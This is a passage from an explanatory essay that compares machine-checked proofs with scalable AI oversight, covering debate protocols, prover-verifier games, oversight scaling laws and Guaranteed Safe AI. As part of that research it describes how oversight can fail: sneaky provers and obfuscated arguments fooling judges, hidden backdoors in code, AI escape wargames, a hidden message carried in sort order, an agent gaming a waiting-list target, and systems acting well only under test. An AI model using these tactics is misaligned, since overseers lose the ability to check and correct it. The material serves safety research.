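While explaining a different theorem, *x*² = *x* · *x*, the language model worked out *x*¹, which gave Strat2Rocq the lemma *x*¹ = *x*. CoqHammer can now use this lemma to rewrite the goal as *x*¹ · *x*^*n* = *x*^*n* · *x*¹. Existing theorems about adding exponents, which somebody had already proved by induction, reduce this to *x*^(1 + *n*) = *x*^(*n* + 1), which is true because 1 + *n* = *n* + 1.

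Fang and colleagues call the extracted lemmas proof strategies, though many are as small as *x*¹ = *x*. The lemmas help in the same way a growing library does.

The researchers tested this on 2,394 theorems from four Rocq projects, including a verified C compiler, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the language model:

| Prover | Theorems proved without the lemmas | With the lemmas |
|---|---|---|
| CoqHammer | 880 | 998 |
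| Language model | 1,128 | 1,158 |
| Language model with CoqHammer | 1,401 | 1,457 |

With the lemmas, CoqHammer proved 13.4% more theorems, which closed almost half the gap between it and the language model. About 43% of the improvement came from theorems that people had originally proved by induction.

About half of the model's steps never became lemmas. In one case the model's output included the false rule that if *P* implies *Q* and *P* is false, then *Q* must be false too. Rain makes the street wet, for example, but the street can be wet without rain. Rocq would reject a lemma based on this mistake.

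The gain might be smaller on an unfamiliar project. For each test, Strat2Rocq had already extracted lemmas from the other two thirds of the theorems, many from the same projects and sometimes the same files. Newer language models could probably supply more lemmas, but anyone who can use such a model directly would also have less reason to use the hammer.

### What is left to read

If an AI system writes a program, its specification and a proof that the two match, you don't need to read the proof as long as you trust the proof checker. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected that the difficulty would move to the specification once proofs became easy to produce. A project from November 2026 gives an idea of how much people may still have to read.

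Google DeepMind's agents proved security properties of libsignal, the code behind the messaging app Signal. One property, forward secrecy, means someone who steals your current keys can't use them to read your earlier messages. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and rules for how the processor behaves. People guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and other agents then searched for proofs on their own.

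A reader can therefore skip more than 99% of the text, but some 500 pages remain. They also have to notice that the theorems are about a test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not all of libsignal, as EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out.

The rules for the processor are necessary because the theorems are about machine code. The alternative is to have an AI system read the source code and describe it in a formal language, but then somebody has to compare the description with the code. Tolmach and Klaus give two examples of what can go wrong:

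- Researchers asked Claude to describe how Etcd, a database that runs on several computers, keeps its copies in agreement. Claude essentially reproduced the description in the original paper on the algorithm, which had little to do with Etcd's code.
- In a description of ZooKeeper, a similar system, old votes stayed in the count. If a computer votes for one leader and then switches to another, the real code keeps only the new vote, but the description kept both.

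Across leading language models, such descriptions scored near 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the real code. A valid proof about the wrong description isn't a proof about the program, though it may still help people find bugs.

Exceptions in the theorem are easy to miss too. Leip describes a proof that whenever a complete program on an x86 processor reaches `main`, where the program's own code begins, the run ends in a specified way. A run that crashes before `main` therefore doesn't violate the theorem. The proof also assumes one specific processor and that Linux never refuses certain memory requests. Leip states these limits openly, but someone who hears only that the program is "verified" wouldn't guess them.

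Specifications can be made easier to check. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* warns that a full cryptographic protocol can require a person to check a thousand lines of Lean. The company had Claude show the English theorems next to the Lean versions, which made checking much faster. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes an executable specification, so people can compare its results with known correct answers. You can also test a specification on programs it should reject. For example, the first sorting specification accepts a program that always returns the empty list, which shows that the specification is too weak. Such tests matter most when one system writes both the specification and the program, because it can write a bad program that satisfies its own weak specification.

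For some programs, you can check each result instead of proving anything about the code. In *Vibe Coding an LLM-powered Theorem Prover*, Hou (2026) had language models write all the code for an automatic prover. The models struggled with the part that fills and repairs gaps in proofs. But Isabelle checks the prover's proofs, as it does with Sledgehammer.

Keles wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead say which properties of which program they have proved. seL4 had bugs even though peer reviewers examined it closely and other researchers built on it. New proofs now appear much too fast for that kind of scrutiny. Keles also doubts that all software can have a complete specification. A database has a fairly well-defined job, but there is no formula for a good user interface, so somebody still has to try the program.

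## What carries over to the oversight of AI

A person can rely on a theorem even if a far more capable system proved it and nobody has followed the proof. Most tasks people give AI systems offer no such security. Matching the parts of machine-assisted proof with their counterparts in scalable oversight helps show what is missing. The kernel corresponds to a trusted judge, the blueprint to a division of the task into parts, and the hammer to an untrusted assistant. Understanding a proof corresponds to having output that people can read and check, and the formal statement corresponds to the instructions or reward an AI system gets.

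Each of the five matches fails in some respect. Practical experience is also scarce. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no documented case of a leading AI company using debate or similar protocols in production, so the evidence for these protocols comes from theorems and fairly small experiments.

### A judge in place of a kernel

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly. Two systems each give an answer and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which system said the most useful true things, and the winner gets the reward.

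Suppose someone asks A and B where to go on holiday. A says Alaska, and B says Bali, which sounds warmer. A objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and B replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The person can follow this one line of argument to a claim they can judge, without hearing everything there is to know about Alaska and Bali.

This works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues call that an empirical question, but they use complexity theory to show how much a weak judge could gain if it's true. They replace the judge with a fast program H, where "fast" means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. For a question *q*:

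- With no help, H can only answer questions it can work out itself, by computing H(*q*).
- If A supplies evidence *x*, H can also settle whether there is an *x* that makes H(*q*, *x*) true.
- If B can reply with *y*, H can settle whether there is an *x* that makes H(*q*, *x*, *y*) true for every *y*.
- If the number of turns can grow with the question, H can settle everything in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems that a program can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

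A proof assistant belongs on the second line, where *x* is the proof and H is the kernel. Debate would extend further, to questions with no known short proof.

Counting primes is a good example. There are 25 primes below 100, but suppose A claims there are 26. A also has to say how many are below 50. If A correctly answers 15, A is claiming 11 primes from 50 to 99. There are only 10, so B points to that half. They keep halving the range, and after at most seven rounds A has to defend a claim about a single number, perhaps that 91 is prime. The judge finds that 91 is 7 × 13. For numbers up to 2^*n* this takes about *n* rounds, so a judge who can add and test one number could settle a count that would take far too long to do number by number.

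Real judges can believe a debater without checking. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had a stronger language model answer programming and logic problems and a weaker one judge the answers. In "consultancy", only the model that proposed the answer argued for it, while in their version of debate a critic also said whether it agreed with the answer.

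Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognizing right answers and wrong ones, and most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings without a gain, judges checked much less once a critic had spoken and treated its opinion as evidence, whereas a proof assistant's kernel checks every step regardless of who wrote it.

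Leaving out the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so one independent critique may be enough. But five pairings is a very small sample, and the three that benefited also had the most capable models. Elasky and colleagues could also check every verdict against a known correct result, which isn't possible for most tasks debate is meant for.

### When nobody checks every part

Lean counts a blueprint as proved only when every gap has a proof, whereas the judge in a debate looks at one path through the argument and relies on the opponent to find any bad step. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) compares debate with "factored cognition", in which a person splits a hard task into subtasks that each take a manageable time. That person can check every subtask if there are few enough.

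Sometimes a debater can't find the flaw in an opponent's argument. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, which they call an obfuscated argument.

One example is a number with about 600 digits that is the product of two large primes. Fast tests show that it isn't prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find its factors. A falsely claims that it is prime because it has no factors in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. B knows that one of these claims is wrong but not which. Whichever half B picks, A splits it again, until only one candidate is left. The judge tests that candidate and almost certainly finds that it isn't a factor, so A seems to have been right.

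Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work, because B could explain to the judge that factors are hard to find. The physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones. To make an argument like these, a debater picks a subclaim that would be true about half the time even if the debater's answer is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats. With ten independent subclaims, the chance that all are true is about 1 in 1,000, but even the debater who made them doesn't know which ones are false.

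Honest arguments are long too, and an opponent can always say there must be a mistake somewhere. In two partly expanded honest arguments, with around 30 claims each, the largest gap between the debaters' probabilities for a single basic step was about 100% versus 96%. If 30 independent steps each have a 96% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 29%. So the judge has to tell a step that is 96% likely to be right from one that is certain, which few people can do.

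One solution is the debate protocol described in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), in which the debater with the right answer gets the larger expected reward even with limited computing power. But as Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) explain in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, the debaters then have to write out the complete argument, much as in a formal proof.

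Their own protocol keeps the debate short by giving the two systems different jobs. The prover splits its claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives each one a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. In the last round a person judges. Leaving out a factor that makes later rounds count for more, the prover's reward in each round is

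`direction × (result − probability)`

The direction is 1 for "too low" and −1 for "too high", and the result is 1 if the subclaim turns out true and 0 if it turns out false. Before the last round, the result comes from the estimator's own probabilities for the next set of subclaims, so the prover is in effect betting that the estimator is inconsistent.

Suppose exactly one of four subclaims is false, but neither the prover nor the estimator can identify it. The estimator gives each a probability of 75%. If the prover picks one at random and answers "too low", it gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 one time in four, for an average of zero. If all four subclaims are true and the prover can determine this, it gains 0.25 every time. So obfuscation no longer benefits the prover, and the estimator doesn't have to find the flaw.

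However, the estimator can also defeat some correct arguments by giving many subclaims slightly too low a probability. An honest prover therefore needs a *stable* argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong.

For example, suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. If ten of those 40, chosen at random, are wrong, the majority is gone. Each of the 40 has a 1/4 chance of being wrong and the conclusion is certainly lost, so ρ is 4. In a proof with 1,000 steps, one wrong step is enough to lose the conclusion. If we choose that step at random, each step has a 1/1,000 chance of being wrong, so ρ is 1,000.

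Formal proofs are therefore close to the worst case for this protocol, which would save little or nothing over checking every step. The protocol is better suited to questions with a lot of overlapping evidence, where a proof assistant is usually no help. Even there, the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

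The first version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected paper dates from July 2026.

### Help from an untrusted assistant

A bad hint from one of Sledgehammer's outside provers wastes time but does no other damage, because Isabelle builds its own proof.

Someone who asks a chatbot for advice can't usually rebuild the answer like this. They are like a judge in consultancy, where a bad hint can do harm. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews experiments in which the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges were less accurate than in debate, and many of their errors with human consultants occurred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

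The paper proposes that users accept an answer only if it passes checks that each have a limited chance of passing a false claim. If three independent checks each pass a false claim at most one time in ten, all three will pass it at most one time in a thousand. This approach resembles Sledgehammer, but somebody has to find checks with known error rates.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) also works with a single AI system, partly because a debate between two equally able systems, one of them truthful, may not be realistic. Existing methods for checking a single prover don't carry over directly when the computation consults human judgement. The paper shows that checking is still possible if the result would stay the same when a small share of the human answers were wrong, or if the human answers follow a certain algebraic pattern. The drug example would meet the first condition, but a chain of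 1,000 necessary steps would not.

A weak overseer can also help a stronger system improve. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) reports that criticism from weaker models improved stronger ones even when it gave only a general direction for revision. According to the paper, a weak overseer can criticize an answer more easily than judge or label it. Neural provers already revise drafts in response to criticism, but Lean then checks whether the result is a proof. Without such a check, it's hard to know whether a revision is better or just closer to what the critic prefers.

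### Solutions that people can follow

A Lean proof can be easy for the kernel to check and almost impossible for people to read. When a person has to check an AI's output, the output must be readable.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a language model only to get the right answers to grade-school mathematics problems. It became very accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge a solution got slower and less accurate as training went on.

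The researchers then trained a prover together with a much smaller verifier. In each round, the verifier learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, and the prover played a randomly chosen role, either "helpful" or "sneaky". Both roles earned a high reward for solutions that convinced the verifier, but the helpful prover's solutions had to be right and the sneaky prover's had to be wrong. The verifier learned from these solutions in the next round.

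Over several rounds the verifier became harder to fool. The helpful prover became more accurate, and people could judge its solutions as accurately as those of the original model. But it never became as accurate as the model trained only for right answers. The researchers call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well, but training became unstable when it had only a ten-thousandth. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes too easily.

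Early sneaky solutions had several obvious mistakes, while later ones might have a single small flaw. In one published example, the prover translated the word problem into the wrong equation, which is much like a misformalization. People also got worse at catching the flaws, although this comes from a pilot study whose design had problems.

All of this requires knowing the right answers during training. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that the method is less useful where those answers are expensive or unavailable. They hope that legibility will carry over from one kind of problem to another.

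They also suggest having one model find the answer and another turn its reasoning into a readable justification, which might reduce the tax. A reader could still check the justification, but it might not describe how the first model got its answer. OpenAI's written and formal Navier–Stokes proofs differ in a similar way. Such a justification is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the answer is right, but it could mislead someone who wants to know why the model gave it.

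Researchers have hoped for more than checkable answers. The talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes the aim that every answer people rely on should ultimately rest on something a human "fully understood". Mathematicians who cite the Riemann hypothesis now rely on a proof that nobody fully understands.

### How much stronger can the overseen system be?

HOL Light's 500-line kernel doesn't need to change when the prover gets smarter, unless the prover gets smart enough to exploit a bug in it. Other overseers do need to improve as the systems they oversee improve, and Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure by how much in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from subverting oversight.

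The researchers used the Elo system from chess to rate each model in each role. A player who is *g* points weaker wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(*g*/400)), which is 1 in 11 for a gap of 400 points. They then compared these ratings with the models' general ability, as measured by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers.

They also considered nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a still stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so two steps with an 80% chance each give 64% overall. With the best number of steps, they estimated these success rates for a total gap of 400 points in general ability:

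| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify one hidden opponent | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must pick the right one of two answers | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find out whether a program has a hidden flaw | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games partly because a judge who tosses a coin is right 50% of the time, while random play in the other games almost never succeeds.

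The relationship between ability and ratings is more encouraging for debate. On one set of questions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the attacker more than the overseer, mainly because stronger models more often wrote a backdoor that worked, not because they hid it better.

These success rates are estimates from lines fitted to the game results, not direct observations of nested oversight. The games are simple, the models acted deceptively only because they were instructed to, and today's models are far more capable than those studied. The rates are a poor guide to the risk from any real system, but the study does show that oversight can get harder or easier with scale, depending on the task.

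### Writing down what a safe system does

If a proof passes the kernel, it proves the formal statement, but a high reward is much weaker evidence that an AI system has done what people wanted. In one experiment, Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier. By the end of training, fewer than 20% of its answers were right.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes replacing such judgements with something closer to a formal proof. Its approach has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* shows that the system meets the specification according to the model. For a system that runs a chemical plant, the specification might be that a tank stays below 50 degrees, and the verifier would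 have to prove this, or prove a limit on the chance of overheating.

They argue that testing alone can't give enough assurance. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safety measures within a day. Test inputs may differ from those in later use, and a deceptive system could behave well only when it detects a test. Engineers faced a similar problem with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of how bridges work later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

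Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far too many for verification tools. Hatfield-Dodds also objects that the framework only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. One proposal would require machines that make DNA to prove that each sequence is safe for people, which Hatfield-Dodds thinks would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

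Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* adds that engineers have understood such limits for decades. One of his examples, which *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes, is the Perseverance Mars lander. Its developers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but not that the lander would land safely.

The reply to the point about parameters is quite convincing. The framework can check each output before anyone acts on it, so it doesn't require a proof about the AI system's inner workings. A kernel likewise checks a proof without checking the prover that produced it.

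*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* also argues that a world model can be cautious instead of exact. For example, one could show that a virus can't infect people by showing that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell, without simulating a human body. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it wouldn't let a dangerous virus through. If the real world starts to depart from the model, a monitor can switch to a simpler backup system.

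This helps only if the cautious model covers everything that could go wrong. The reply also concedes that its wider plan for biosecurity is too hard for current technology. In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a co-author of the DNA proposal says people should design systems from the start so that their safety can be proved. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents learn models that people can analyse formally, and cites work that measures how far such a model is from the original. But the paper mostly describes a research programme, not a finished method.

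Harm and intent are even harder to formalize than physics. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that neither "harm" nor "cause" is easy to define. An injection hurts, but most people wouldn't call a vaccination harmful. Defenders of the approach reply that each application needs only its own list of states to avoid, such as the overheated tank. They accept that this won't work for chatbots, because natural language is too open, and that it is less suitable when the result depends on what individual people do.

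Recent funding decisions suggest where the approach is most practical. Dalrymple led a programme on it at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research agency. In November 2025, the agency announced that it had dropped the programme's machine-learning track and was widening its work on mathematical tools, including those for verifying software and hardware (ARIA, 2025). According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the first applications will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2* also raises the question of how people and AI can write and review formal specifications together, the part of the work for which the agents verifying software still needed people.

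### Reading only the statement

Someone who only wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true can safely leave the whole strategy to an AI system and read only the statement it proved. Any valid proof will do, so it doesn't matter which one the system chose or why. They still need the right statement, a working checker and somewhere safe to run the code.

Oversight gets more complicated when several answers satisfy the statement and people will use the one they get. For example, if a program sorts a list by surname and may put 20 people called Smith in any order, there are enough possible orders to hide a 12-letter message in a correctly sorted list.

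The specification can prevent this by requiring people with the same surname to stay in their original order, so that only one output is correct. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes requiring a unique solution for powerful AI systems in general. The system would have to prove that its solution is the only correct one. It could then either give that answer or decline, and this choice conveys at most one bit of information. When requiring uniqueness is too strict, one could instead limit how much information the choice of answer can carry.

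A uniqueness proof covers the system's answer but not its other behaviour, such as how long it takes. Most useful work also has no unique solution. Nobody could write a specification that only one good bridge design or essay would satisfy.

When an agent acts in the world, the way it reaches a goal has effects beyond the goal itself. Suppose a clinic tells an agent to get its waiting list below 100 people. The agent could arrange more appointments or delete names, and either would meet the target. The clinic could forbid deletions, but the agent might then fill the schedule with the quickest cases and leave the sickest patients waiting. Someone has to either include every side effect that matters in the statement of the goal, which requires a good world model, or check what the agent plans to do.

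Some oversight methods apply to individual actions. Irving and colleagues suggest a separate debate about each action during training, since an agent can choose its next action only after taking the previous one. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) combines statistical calibration with methods that make agents act conservatively, to get formal guarantees for agents that take many actions in sequence.

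Even a mathematical proof can belong in this group if people care about more than the theorem. The sphere packing team also wanted to understand the proof and build a library, and nobody could tell from the formal statement whether Gauss had helped with either.
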